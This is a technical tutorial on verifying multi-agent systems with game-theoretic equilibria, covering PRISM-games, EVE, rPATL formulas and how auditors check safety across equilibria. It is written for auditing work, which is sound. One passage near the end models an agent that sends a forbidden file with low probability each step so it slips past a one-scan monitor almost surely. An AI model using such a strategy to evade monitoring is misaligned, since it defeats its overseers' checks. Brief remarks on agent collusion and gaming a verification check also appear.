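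The fair correlated equilibrium removes the problem by using a signal. A fair coin toss selects either "car 2 yields, the others proceed" or "car 2 proceeds, the others yield". Each car's expected payoff is (5 − 5)/2 = 0, and nobody crashes. An ordinary traffic light could do this, since the equilibrium only mixes two Nash equilibria and everyone can see the signal. All three cars do better than in the fair Nash equilibrium, although cars 1 and 3 each get 5 less than in the welfare-optimal one.

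Even with a signal, the fairness rule is incomplete. A signal could tell all three cars to yield three times in four and toss the coin otherwise. A car told to yield knows that the others are probably waiting too, but the risk of a crash is still high enough to make it obey. Even car 3, which has the most to gain from disobeying, would expect −10 from proceeding and about −9.3 from yielding, so this plan is also a correlated equilibrium. Its gap is also zero, so it counts as fair, but each car expects −7.5. The auditor should add a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the fair equilibrium with the highest sum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also mention a different notion of fairness from earlier research, which maximises the lowest payoff. In this game, it would rule out both the −7.5 plan and the fair Nash equilibrium.

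The welfare and fairness rules both depend on the scale of each agent's payoffs, but the fairness rule also depends on their zero point. Adding 10 to all of one car's payoffs raises every sum by 10, so the welfare-optimal equilibrium stays the same, but it also changes the gaps between the cars' payoffs and can change which equilibrium is fair. This is a serious weakness of the fairness rule when the agents are language models, because their behaviour alone doesn't determine a zero point for their payoffs.

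### The reckless driver

With the reckless driver from the previous section, car 2 gets −4.5 instead of −1000 if all three cars proceed. The welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium changes to "car 2 proceeds, the others yield", and the highest sum of payoffs at any Nash equilibrium falls from 5 to −5.

According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the welfare-optimal correlated equilibrium does not change, with car 2 still yielding and the others proceeding. An overview of PRISM-games by Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeats this claim. The claim is very nearly right but cannot be exactly so, because if the signal always recommended that joint action, car 2 would know the other two were about to proceed and would gain 0.5 by proceeding as well.

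The exact answer comes from a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The unknowns are the probabilities of the eight joint actions. The programme maximises the expected sum of payoffs, subject to the condition that no car gains by disobeying. Solving it again with −4.5 puts positive probability on three joint actions:

| Recommendation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Car 2 yields, cars 1 and 3 proceed | 0.999493 |
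| Cars 1 and 2 yield, car 3 proceeds | 0.000502 |
| Car 2 proceeds, cars 1 and 3 yield | 0.000005 |

Let these probabilities be a, b and c. The recommendation with probability b deters car 2 from disobeying. If car 2 disobeys when car 1 is yielding, it crashes into car 3 and gets −1000 instead of −5. Car 2 obeys if its expected loss from disobeying is at least as large as its expected gain, so 995b ≥ 0.5a. However, car 1 is now sometimes told to yield while car 2 is also yielding, and it could gain 10 by proceeding. To deter car 1, the signal must occasionally send car 2 through while car 1 yields, which requires 995c ≥ 10b. The plan that reduces the total payoff least makes both conditions equalities. The payoffs are then about (4.995, −5.000, 5.000), so the total falls by only 0.005.

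Independent randomisation cannot achieve this with so small a loss in payoff. The changed game has a Nash equilibrium close to the old arrangement, in which car 3 always proceeds, car 1 yields about once in 2,000 times, and car 2 proceeds about 1% of the time. But occasional crashes wipe out car 1's advantage. The payoffs are about (−5, −5, 4), and their sum is lower than when car 2 goes first.

Unlike the traffic light, the corrected correlated plan requires private recommendations. Car 2 obeys only because it can't tell whether car 1 has been told to yield. If all three cars could see every recommendation, car 2 would ignore its own in nearly every case, and no plan could achieve a sum above −5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the signals as public, although their definition gives each player its own signal. With AI agents, an orchestrator would have to send each agent its recommendation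 privately, and the plan would fail if the agents shared a log or told each other what they had been asked to do.

The uncorrected plan also shows that the size of a deviation gain can reveal little about how dangerous the deviation is. Car 2 gains only 0.5 by deviating, but if it does, car 1 drops from 5 to −1000 and car 3 from 5 to −100.

### Who gains from a signal, and what fairness costs

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the settings on four larger games that each run over many steps. The results are equilibria computed from models, so they show what players could achieve by following the plans, but they aren't evidence that real agents would follow them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have published the models, properties and log files, so others can rerun the comparisons.

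In slotted ALOHA, each user has one packet to send and wants to send it as quickly as possible. If k users transmit at once, each packet gets through with probability q/k. A signal doesn't improve the total expected time, because in both the Nash and the correlated welfare-optimal equilibrium, the users take turns, and anyone who fails lets the rest try before trying again. The first user in line has the shortest expected time and the last has the longest.

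In ALOHA, the signal helps when the goal is fairness. The tool could compute the fair Nash equilibrium only for two users. Both choose at random between transmitting and waiting, so they sometimes collide. Under the fair correlated equilibrium, a shared signal determines who sends next. At first every user is equally likely to be next, and later those who have had fewer chances to send are more likely. All users then have the same expected time, and the total is within 2% of the welfare-optimal total. The fair Nash equilibrium is further from the optimum because the users cannot coordinate.

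In the power control game, a mobile phone that raises its transmission power gets a better signal but drains its battery and interferes with the other phones. With two users, the welfare-optimal Nash and correlated equilibria are again the same. When both batteries are nearly empty, one user tries to raise power first. If that works, that user's battery runs out, and the second user can raise power without causing interference. Going first earns a different reward from going second, so under the fair correlated equilibrium a coin toss decides the order, which makes the users' expected rewards equal.

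With three users, the signal does raise the rewards. If an attempt to increase power fails, the signal in the correlated equilibrium can select which user tries next, so only one user increases power at a time. In the Nash equilibrium, the users decide independently and sometimes increase power together. This comparison uses a small version of the game because the Nash equilibrium computation did not finish for larger ones.

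In a public good game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund, which is multiplied by a factor f and split equally among them. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) analyses a single round in which three players can each invest 0, 5 or 10 euros. If f = 2, a player gets back only two thirds of each euro it invests, whatever the others do. So nobody invests and nobody makes a profit, although each would gain 10 euros if all three invested everything. A signal cannot help in this round, because a player would disobey any recommendation to invest.

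If f = 3, each player gets back exactly what it invests, plus a share of what the others invest. A player's own investment therefore doesn't affect its profit, so every combination of investments is an equilibrium. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list only two, all investing and none investing. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, everyone invests everything and makes a profit of 20 euros. The selection rule picks this outcome only because it in effect assumes that indifferent players will do what helps the others. An auditor should check for cases where players are indifferent before relying on a welfare-optimal prediction, since an AI agent that gives no weight to the others' profits has no reason to break a tie in their favour.

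For the version that lasts three months, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that correlation increases each player's expected capital and the total. The fair correlated equilibrium gives all three players the same amount and lowers the total only slightly. The researchers report a similar pattern for investors who choose each month whether to buy shares, wait or cash in, in a market that sometimes bars them from acting. Correlation can improve the investors' returns. Choosing a fair equilibrium leaves some of them worse off, but the loss is limited, especially with correlated equilibria.

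In games with many steps, "welfare-optimal" means only that PRISM-games picks the best equilibrium separately in each state, given the values it has computed for later states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this local optimality. It can miss an equilibrium with a higher total over the whole game, because the threat of a worse equilibrium later can sometimes sustain better behaviour now. A low welfare-optimal value therefore doesn't rule out a better equilibrium for the agents.

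### When agents can depart together

Nash and correlated equilibria only rule out gains by one agent acting alone, but agents that can exchange messages might agree to change their behaviour together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can switch strategies in a way that benefits all its members while everyone else stays put. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) studies a related concept, the core, for agents that can make binding agreements. A strategy profile is in the core if no group has a joint deviation that would benefit all its members whatever the remaining agents did in response. The fair Nash equilibrium of the three cars is neither a strong Nash equilibrium nor in the core, because all three would gain by switching together to "car 2 yields, the others proceed". The core is the more permissive concept, since it lets the remaining agents deter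 a group with retaliation that would hurt themselves. In the paper's games, which don't involve chance, the core always contains at least one profile if each agent has a goal that it either achieves or doesn't. If agents instead maximise their average payoff over time, the core can be empty with three or more players. In the paper's example, three players can stay in a starting state where each gets a payoff of −1, or move for good to one of three other states, with payoffs (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). All three would gain by leaving the starting state, but whichever other state they settle on, two of them could have forced a different one that both prefer. An auditor who expects collusion may therefore find that no arrangement is stable against it.

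| Choice | What it assumes | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Agents randomise separately and respond as well as possible to one another | It needs no shared infrastructure | It leaves out behaviour that depends on a shared signal |
| Correlated | Agents receive and believe signals from a trusted source | It can raise payoffs or equalise them at little cost, and the welfare-optimal version is usually faster to compute | A faulty source can cause harm even if every agent obeys, and some plans need private signals |
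| Welfare-optimal | Payoffs are on a common scale, and agents settle on a good total | It gives a designer a target for the whole group | One agent may bear all the cost, and the prediction may depend on how agents break ties |
| Fair | Payoffs have a common scale and a common zero point | It suits owners who would reject an unequal plan | It can select a result that is bad for everyone |
| Strong Nash or core | Agents can coordinate a joint departure | It covers collusion | There may be no such profile, and the PRISM-games logic of 2022 has no query for either |

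## Stating the safety question: some equilibrium or every equilibrium

After choosing a type of equilibrium and a selection rule, the auditor must write the property to check. PRISM-games takes properties in rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) added an operator for Nash equilibria to rPATL. A formula with this operator only measures how well the players do by their own goals, though an auditor could easily mistake it for a safety check.

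### The equilibrium operator, symbol by symbol

In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues published in 2022, a formula looks like this:

⟨⟨C₁ : … : Cₘ⟩⟩ (⋆₁, ⋆₂) max ≥ x (P[ψ₁] + … + P[ψₘ])

- C₁ to Cₘ are the coalitions. Every player belongs to exactly one, and a coalition can have a single member.
- ⋆₁ is the type of equilibrium, either NE (Nash) or CE (correlated).
- ⋆₂ is the selection rule, either SW (social welfare) or SF (social fairness).
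- "max" means that the coalitions want their objectives to be high. For costs such as time or energy, the user writes "min".
- "≥ x" is a threshold for the sum of the objectives. The user can also write <, ≤ or >, or put "=?" to get the sum itself.
- P[ψᵢ] is the objective of coalition i, the probability that ψᵢ comes true. ψᵢ can be X a (a holds in the next state), a U b (a holds until b does) or a U≤k b (the same, with b arriving within k steps). F b, "eventually b", is short for "true U b". If the user writes R instead of P throughout, the objectives are expected rewards.

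The formula is true in a state if some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the chosen type meets the selection rule and has a sum that passes the threshold. For the shared-tool game, an auditor could write

⟨⟨p1 : p2⟩⟩ (NE, SW) max ≥ 1.5 (P[F≤2 done1] + P[F≤2 done2]).

In English, the property is that if each agent cares only about finishing its own job, there is a welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium in which the agents' probabilities of finishing within two steps add up to at least 1.5. The threshold applies only to the sum, so 0.75 each and 0.9 with 0.6 would both pass.

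The second example comes from the ALOHA study, here with three users:

⟨⟨usr1 : usr2 : usr3⟩⟩ (CE, SF) min =? (Rᵗⁱᵐᵉ[F s1] + Rᵗⁱᵐᵉ[F s2] + Rᵗⁱᵐᵉ[F s3])

In English, this means finding a fair correlated equilibrium among three users who each want to get their packet through as quickly as possible, and reporting their total expected time.

All welfare-optimal equilibria have the same sum, so whether the formula is true doesn't depend on which one the solver finds, but fair equilibria can have different sums. At the intersection in the previous section, one fair plan gave the three cars a total of 0 and another gave them −22.5. A formula with the SF rule and a threshold of −10 is therefore true because one fair plan meets the threshold, even though the other doesn't.

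### Checking an event that is in nobody's payoff

The operator takes one objective for each coalition, which is what the coalition tries to achieve. It has no separate way to specify an event that matters to the auditor but not to the agents. Adding `collided` to agent 1's objective would make agent 1 care about collisions, creating a different game with different equilibria.

The way around this is to compute the equilibrium first and check the safety event afterwards. PRISM-games solves a one-round game in each state and can store the solutions, which together make up a strategy profile. The strategies need some memory, because an agent's choice can depend on how many steps are left and on who has already reached a goal. The auditor exports the profile and fixes it in the model. With no choices left to make, the game becomes a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from s to s′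 is

P(s, s′) = Σ σ₁(s)(a₁) · … · σₙ(s)(aₙ) · δ(s, a)(s′).

The sum runs over all joint actions a, and s now includes the contents of the strategies' memory. For a correlated equilibrium, the probability that the signal recommends a replaces the product of the σᵢ. An ordinary query, P=? [F≤2 collided], then gives the probability of a collision within two steps.

Suppose that in the first step each agent uses the tool with probability 1/2, and that in the second step any unfinished agent uses it. (This profile is not an equilibrium, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) The agents collide in the first step with probability 1/4. With probability 1/4 they both wait, and then they collide in the second step. With probability 1/2 only one of them uses the tool, and if that attempt fails, which happens with probability 0.2, they also collide in the second step. The probability of a collision is therefore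 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6. Each agent finishes with probability 0.55, so the sum of the objectives is 1.1, which is not enough to work out the collision probability.

The definition of payoffs in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) explains why this works. A fixed profile determines the probability of every possible play, and both a player's payoff and the probability of a collision are averages over those plays.

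The exported profile is still only one equilibrium. If several equilibria tie under the selection rule, the collision probability the auditor sees depends on which one the solver happened to return.

### E-Nash and A-Nash

Rational verification deals with the whole set of equilibria and keeps the property separate from the agents' goals. Let NE(G) be the set of Nash equilibria of a game G without chance, let π(σ) be the run that the profile σ produces, and let φ be a property in linear temporal logic (LTL). In symbols, the two basic questions are:

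- E-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for some σ in NE(G)?
- A-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(G)?

A property φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium violates it. A program that can solve E-Nash can therefore also solve A-Nash by checking whether any equilibrium satisfies ¬φ.

The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) accepts both questions directly. The user describes each agent as a module in the Simple Reactive Modules Language (SRML). A module controls some true-or-false variables and has guarded commands for changing them, much like a PRISM module but without probabilities. When several commands are available, the agent chooses one using its strategy, which is a deterministic finite-state machine. The user gives each agent an LTL goal, which the agent either achieves or doesn't, and enters φ as a separate formula.

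To find an equilibrium, EVE goes through the possible sets of winners, meaning agents that achieve their goals. Winners can't gain by changing their strategies, but losers might, so the run has to stay in states where the other agents could permanently block any loser's goal if that loser changed its strategy. EVE searches for a run of this kind that satisfies the winners' goals and φ.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* tries this on two robots in a grid with obstacles, such as a warehouse. Each robot has to move at every step, and its goal is to eventually reach the opposite corner. The safety property is that the robots never occupy the same square, which is not part of either robot's goal. In one 4 × 4 layout, no equilibrium is free of crashes, because one robot has nowhere to wait while the other passes. In another layout, both robots have a place to wait, and a safe equilibrium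 exists.

These answers are for E-Nash. A-Nash fails even in the good layout. The robots have no deadline, and in the model a crash doesn't stop them, so they can run into each other and then carry on to their corners. Both still achieve their goals, and neither could gain by acting differently, so the profile with the crash is also an equilibrium.

### Which answer an assurance claim needs

An auditor who tells a client that a group of agents is safe usually needs to show that the safety property holds in every equilibrium. If it holds only in some equilibria, as in the record game, the agents could equally well settle on a harmful one.

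Whether some equilibrium is safe is the right question for a designer who can install the strategies. A negative answer is also informative. In the layout where one robot has nowhere to wait, no choice of strategies is both stable and safe, so the warehouse has to change. An auditor can instead ask whether some equilibrium leads to a disaster. If one does, EVE returns its strategies, and the auditor can see from them how the disaster happens.

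The objection to requiring safety in every equilibrium is that some equilibria are unlikely to occur. Two delivery robots are unlikely to seek each other out, crash and drive on, and a Nash equilibrium can also rest on threats that no agent would carry out. A failed A-Nash check is therefore a reason to examine the counterexample rather than proof that the system is unsafe. Here the counterexample shows that the goals are too loose. If the robots' goals also included arriving quickly, the detour would no longer be an equilibrium, though crashes on the shortest route might remain. Requiring subgame-perfect equilibria rules out the empty threats. The report to the client should state what the auditor excluded, because the guarantee no longer covers it.

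An auditor who knows only one agent's program can use the Leader variant from the first section, which checks that program against every rational response of the other agents. The program may leave some choices open. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) handles this by building Leader's program into the game and giving the open choices to an extra player called Demon, whose payoff is always zero. Demon can't gain by choosing differently, so any way of filling in the program is compatible with equilibrium, and checking every equilibrium covers them all.

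### When there is no equilibrium

A claim about every equilibrium is automatically true if there are none. A game can have no equilibrium in EVE because EVE doesn't allow randomised strategies. If two agents play matching pennies, for example, EVE would return true for both "the record is never corrupted in any equilibrium" and "the record is corrupted in every equilibrium". EVE has a separate check for whether an equilibrium exists, which an auditor should run first.

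Even then, "no equilibrium" only means none among the strategies that the tool considers. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* compares EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on a game with three players. Only EVE found an equilibrium, because its strategies can react to the actions of other players, while the other tools' strategies depend only on the states. On another family of games, EVE and PRALINE found equilibria in the versions with 6, 9 and 12 states. MCMAS found none in the 12-state version, because its strategies have no memory. An auditor who relied on MCMAS could have certified that every equilibrium of that game has almost any given property, since such a claim is trivially true when there are no equilibria.

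*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* calls a related problem the "temptation of chaos". In its example, the players care about their long-run average reward and Leader always gets 0. Yet the claim that Leader gets more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium passes, because there is no such equilibrium. A developer whose agent has to pass this kind of check would have an incentive to make the other agents' situation so unstable that no equilibrium exists. Brice and colleagues propose a stricter check, which finds the smallest ε for which ε-equilibria exist and requires the claim to hold in all of them. In the example, this ε is 1, and Leader passes only for thresholds below 0, as expected for a player that always gets 0.

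Rajasekaran and Vardi note that games with a fixed number of steps always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players may randomise, and that one can find it by working backwards from the last step. A claim about every equilibrium of such a game, including the shared-tool game, is therefore not vacuous.

### Probability one or a threshold

In a game with chance, one profile can lead to many runs, so "the agent achieves its goal" and "the property holds" need new definitions. Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021) extend rational verification to such games in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. They count a formula as satisfied if it holds with probability one. Rajasekaran and Vardi point out that this makes it possible to reuse methods for games without chance.

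Goals of this kind suit agents that can retry indefinitely, but not the shared-tool game, where even an agent with the tool to itself for both steps finishes with probability only 0.96. If the agents cared only about finishing with certainty, no change of strategy could help them, and every profile would be an equilibrium, including the one where both always use the tool. Checking every equilibrium would then mean checking every possible behaviour, as an ordinary model checker does.

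In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) let each agent maximise the probability of its LTL goal. Their main question is whether a property holds with probability one in some equilibrium without randomised strategies. They prove that this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game, and then study restrictions on the strategies. The property must hold with probability one, whereas an auditor would more often want to know whether the probability of a collision stays below some limit.

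The same two questions apply to agents that can make binding agreements. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (Stan, Najib and colleagues, 2023) calls them E-Core and A-Core, after the core from the previous section. The agents in these games communicate over channels that lose messages at random. When every agent wants its goal met with probability one, the core always contains at least one profile, so A-Core cannot hold merely because the core is empty. Both questions are undecidable for LTL goals in general, but become decidable if each agent only wants to reach certain states, or to avoid them, with probability one.

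### What the tools can answer

| Tool | Models | Agents' goals | Strategies | Questions about equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-games | With or without chance | A high or low probability or expected reward | Randomised, with memory | What do the players get in one selected Nash or correlated equilibrium? |
| EVE | Without chance | LTL formulas | Not randomised, with memory | Is there a Nash equilibrium? Does an LTL property hold in some or in every one? |
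| PRALINE | Without chance | Simpler goals, such as reaching or avoiding states | Based on the states visited | Is there a Nash equilibrium, and what does it look like? |
| MCMAS | Without chance | Goals written into a strategy logic formula | Without memory | Is there a Nash equilibrium? |

PRALINE and MCMAS can solve E-Nash and A-Nash indirectly. EVE's developers added two agents to the game that both win if φ holds and otherwise play matching pennies against each other. The enlarged game has an equilibrium only if the original game has one that satisfies φ.

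None of the four tools can directly check what an auditor would most like to know, whether the probability of an event outside the payoffs stays below a given bound in every equilibrium. PRISM-games comes closest if the auditor adds an observer, a player with no choices who receives a large reward if a collision occurs. The set of equilibria does not change, because the observer cannot deviate and the agents' own payoffs stay the same, but the welfare rule now ranks equilibria with many collisions higher. If the search finds a dangerous equilibrium, the auditor has a counterexample. Finding none is weaker than a proof, because PRISM-games optimises one state at a time and may miss the worst equilibrium of the whole game.

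### The two questions for the shared-tool game

Suppose the owner of the build server will accept a collision in at most one run out of four. For a profile σ, let c(σ) be the probability of at least one collision within the two steps. The designer asks whether some subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium has c(σ) ≤ 0.25, while the auditor asks whether every such equilibrium does.

The smallest and largest values of c(σ) among the equilibria are enough to answer both questions, for 0.25 or any other limit. If even the smallest value is above 0.25, the server needs different rules. If 0.25 lies between the two values, safety depends on which equilibrium the agents play.

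## Computing the equilibria

PRISM-games solves a game with a deadline by starting at the last step, where every state is a one-round game because no later steps remain. Solving these games gives the value of each state to each player. With those values, the tool can treat each state at the step before as a one-round game too, and it repeats this back to the start. It keeps only one equilibrium at each state, so in some games it misses equilibria that an auditor needs to know about.

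### Working backwards from the deadline

Suppose each player wants to reach its own goal within k steps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the answer as follows:

1. Turn each coalition into a single player whose actions are the combinations of its members' actions. Three agents with four actions each become one player with 64. This gives the coalition game.
2. With no steps left, a state is worth 1 to a player that has reached its goal and 0 to any other player.
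3. With n steps left, build a one-round game in each state s. Player i's payoff for the joint action a is the expected value of the next state, uᵢ(a) = Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · vᵢ(s′, n − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the objective is a total reward, add the reward for the current step.
4. Find the equilibria of that game and pick one with the selection rule. Store its strategies, and use its payoffs as the values vᵢ(s, n).
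5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until n reaches k.

The stored strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose a player departs from them at several points. After the last departure, everyone follows the stored strategies, so the payoffs in that state's one-round game are correct and the stored choice is a best response. The player therefore loses nothing by undoing that departure. The same argument applies to each earlier departure in turn, so the player cannot gain by departing.

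When one of two players has reached its goal or can no longer do so, as in the wireless example, the tool computes the joint plan that is best for the other. Kwiatkowska and colleagues could not extend this shortcut to three or more players, because letting one of the remaining players control the finished player's actions would give it an unfair advantage over the rest. For these games, the tool instead records which players have finished and gives them the same payoff whatever they do.

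### The shared-tool game

With one step left and both agents unfinished, the payoffs are these, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 uses | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses** | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by using the tool whatever the other agent does, so in the only equilibrium both use it and each finishes with probability 0.2. If only one agent is unfinished, it uses the tool alone and finishes with probability 0.8.

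At the first step, the agents have two steps left. If both use the tool, agent 1 finishes with probability 0.2. Agent 2 finishes with probability 0.2, which leaves agent 1 alone with the tool in the last step. With probability 0.6 neither finishes, and both continue to the last step. Agent 1's payoff is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. An agent that uses the tool alone gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and the agent that waits for it gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both wait, each gets 0.2.

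| | Agent 2 uses | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses** | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.84, 0.68 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.20, 0.20 |

Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. That gives two equilibria without randomisation, in which one agent goes first and the payoffs add up to 1.52. In a third equilibrium both agents randomise. If the other agent uses the tool with probability y, using and waiting are equally good when

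0.48y + 0.84(1 − y) = 0.68y + 0.20(1 − y), so y = 16/21 ≈ 0.762.

Each agent then finishes with probability 0.566.

Two equilibria tie for welfare-optimal here. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the two-player solver breaks such ties in favour of player 1, so the tool would report that agent 1 goes first, with payoffs of 0.84 and 0.68. Listing the agents in the other order would reverse this. The tie-break also carries over from step to step. With three steps instead of two, the tool would again report that agent 1 goes first, with payoffs of 0.968 and 0.904, although sending agent 2 first and giving agent 1 the next turn has the same total and gives each agent 0.936. An auditor should not read such a result as evidence that agent 1 has priority.

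### Solving a one-round game

For two players, PRISM-games uses a method called labelled polytopes, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues already used when they introduced the equilibrium operator. It rests on a simple fact about Nash equilibria: each action is either one that its player never plays or a best response to the other player's strategy. The method attaches labels to strategies to keep track of this. Agent 1's strategy gets a label for each of agent 1's own actions that it never plays, and for each of agent 2's actions that is a best response to it. Agent 2's strategy gets labels in the same way. The pair is an equilibrium exactly when the two strategies together carry the labels of all the actions. (The polytopes are the flat-sided regions of strategies that share a label.)

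In the first step of the shared-tool game, there are four labels: use₁, wait₁, use₂ and wait₂.

| Strategies | Labels of agent 1's strategy | Labels of agent 2's strategy | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses, agent 2 waits | wait₁, wait₂ | use₁, use₂ | none |
| Agent 1 waits, agent 2 uses | use₁, use₂ | wait₁, wait₂ | none |
| Both use with probability 16/21 | use₂, wait₂ | use₁, wait₁ | none |
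| Both use | wait₁, wait₂ | wait₁, wait₂ | use₁, use₂ |

The last pair is not an equilibrium, because both agents use the tool although neither is making a best response.

PRISM-games passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a combination of logical and arithmetic constraints. Whenever the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool adds a constraint that excludes that combination of played actions, and the search continues until the solver finds no more equilibria. The tool then compares the sums of payoffs. It reports that agent 1 goes first, and discards the equilibrium in which both agents randomise because the payoffs add up to only 1.13. An auditor asking about every equilibrium would want the discarded ones too.

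There can be many equilibria when players are indifferent between their actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a game with two actions per player in which each player's payoff depends only on the other's action. Each player can choose either action or a mixture of the two, and all nine combinations of these choices contain an equilibrium, with payoff sums from 2 to 5. Here, the usual trick of deleting actions that are never better than another can remove the equilibrium with the highest sum.

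With three or more players, the payoff from an action involves products of the other players' probabilities, and the problem becomes harder. Kwiatkowska and colleagues go through the possible supports one at a time. A support B lists, for each player i, the set Bᵢ of actions that the player uses with positive probability. For each support, a nonlinear programme looks for the best equilibrium. Its unknowns are the probabilities pᵢ(b), and it maximises the sum of the players' expected payoffs subject to

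- uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(b′, p₋ᵢ) for all b and b′ in Bᵢ,
- uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) for every b in Bᵢ and every a outside it,
- Σ pᵢ(b) = 1, with pᵢ(b) > 0 for every b in Bᵢ.

In words, all the actions a player uses must be equally good, and no unused action may be better.

The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. If all cooperate, each gets 7. If one defects, the defector gets 9 and the others get 3 each. If two defect, they get 5 each and the cooperator gets 0. If all defect, each gets 1. Each player can cooperate, defect or mix the two, so there are 27 supports. If d is the probability that both of the other players defect, a player's expected payoff is higher from defecting than from cooperating by 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d, which is at least 1. Defecting is therefore always better, so no support that includes cooperation by any player contains an equilibrium. The only equilibrium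 is for all three to defect, which gives a total payoff of 3, compared with 21 if all cooperated.

The implementation first uses the SMT solver Z3 to discard impossible supports, then passes the rest to IPOPT, a numerical optimiser. Such optimisers can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, so auditors should treat "welfare-optimal" with some caution when there are three or more players, even for a single round.

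Correlated equilibria are easier, because the unknowns are the probabilities p(a) of the joint actions and nothing multiplies them together. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find the welfare-optimal one with a linear programme:

maximise Σᵢ Σₐ uᵢ(a) · p(a)

subject to

- Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] · p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every player i and all actions aᵢ and bᵢ, summing over a₋ᵢ,
- p(a) ≥ 0 for every joint action a, and Σ p(a) = 1.

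For the first step of the shared-tool game, write UW for "agent 1 uses, agent 2 waits", and likewise UU, WU and WW. The programme is then

maximise 0.96 p(UU) + 1.52 p(UW) + 1.52 p(WU) + 0.40 p(WW)

subject to

- 0.64 p(UW) ≥ 0.20 p(UU), so that agent 1 obeys "use",
- 0.20 p(WU) ≥ 0.64 p(WW), so that agent 1 obeys "wait",
- 0.64 p(WU) ≥ 0.20 p(UU), so that agent 2 obeys "use",
- 0.20 p(UW) ≥ 0.64 p(WW), so that agent 2 obeys "wait",

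with the four probabilities adding up to 1. Any mixture of UW and WU reaches the maximum of 1.52, so a signal can't raise the total. A fair coin between the two gives each agent (0.84 + 0.68)/2 = 0.76. For a fair correlated equilibrium, the tool keeps the constraints and instead minimises the gap between the highest and lowest expected payoffs.

### Collisions in the shared-tool game

When one agent goes first, the collision probability is 0.2, because the agents collide only if it fails and both then use the tool in the last step. In the randomised equilibrium, both use the tool at once and collide with probability 0.580. Exactly one uses it with probability 0.363, and that agent fails a fifth of the time, which adds 0.073. Both wait with probability 0.057 and are then certain to collide. The total collision probability is 0.71.

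At least one equilibrium meets the server owner's limit of 0.25, so a designer who can install the agents' strategies can meet the limit. But not every equilibrium does, so an auditor cannot approve agents that choose their own strategies. Both results hold for any limit from 0.2 up to just below 0.71.

Whether the system passes can depend on the selection rule alone. A query for a welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium leads to a collision probability of 0.2, and the system passes. A query for a fair one returns the randomised equilibrium, because it is the only Nash equilibrium with equal payoffs, and the system fails.

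The linear programme can check every equilibrium more directly. We keep its constraints but replace the payoffs in the objective with the collision probability, p(UU) + 0.2 p(UW) + 0.2 p(WU) + p(WW). The maximum is 313/441 ≈ 0.71, the same as at the randomised Nash equilibrium, and the minimum is 0.2. These bounds cover both Nash and correlated equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one. The method works because the last step has a single equilibrium, which fixes the coefficients 0.2 and 1. In longer games, the coefficients depend on which equilibrium the agents play later.

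### Games without a deadline

If the goals have no deadline, there is no last step to start from. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) points out that there may not even be an exact equilibrium. Suppose an agent wants to get a forbidden file past a monitor that can scan only once. In each step the agent sends or waits, and the monitor scans or holds back. If the agent sends during the scan, the monitor catches it. If it sends before or after the scan, the file gets through. By sending with probability 0.01 in each step, the agent gets the file through with probability at least 0.99, and a lower sending probability brings this closer to 1, but no strategy can guarantee 1. If the agent might send before the scan, the monitor can scan at the first step where that could happen and sometimes catch it. If the agent always waits for the scan, the monitor can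 hold back forever, and the file never gets through. Whatever strategy the agent uses, another one guarantees a higher probability, so there are only ε-equilibria.

For equilibrium queries without a deadline, PRISM-games accepts only models that satisfy a stopping assumption: whatever strategies the players use, the game must with probability 1 reach a point where each player's result can no longer change. The monitor game violates this assumption, and so would the shared-tool game without its deadline, because the players in both could wait forever. To make the shared-tool game satisfy the assumption without a deadline, an auditor could give the server a small chance of closing in each step and make each agent's goal "finish before the server closes". The auditor should then check that the change is realistic, because it also gives the agents a reason to hurry. Kwiatkowska and colleagues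 had to alter some of their own case studies to satisfy the assumption.

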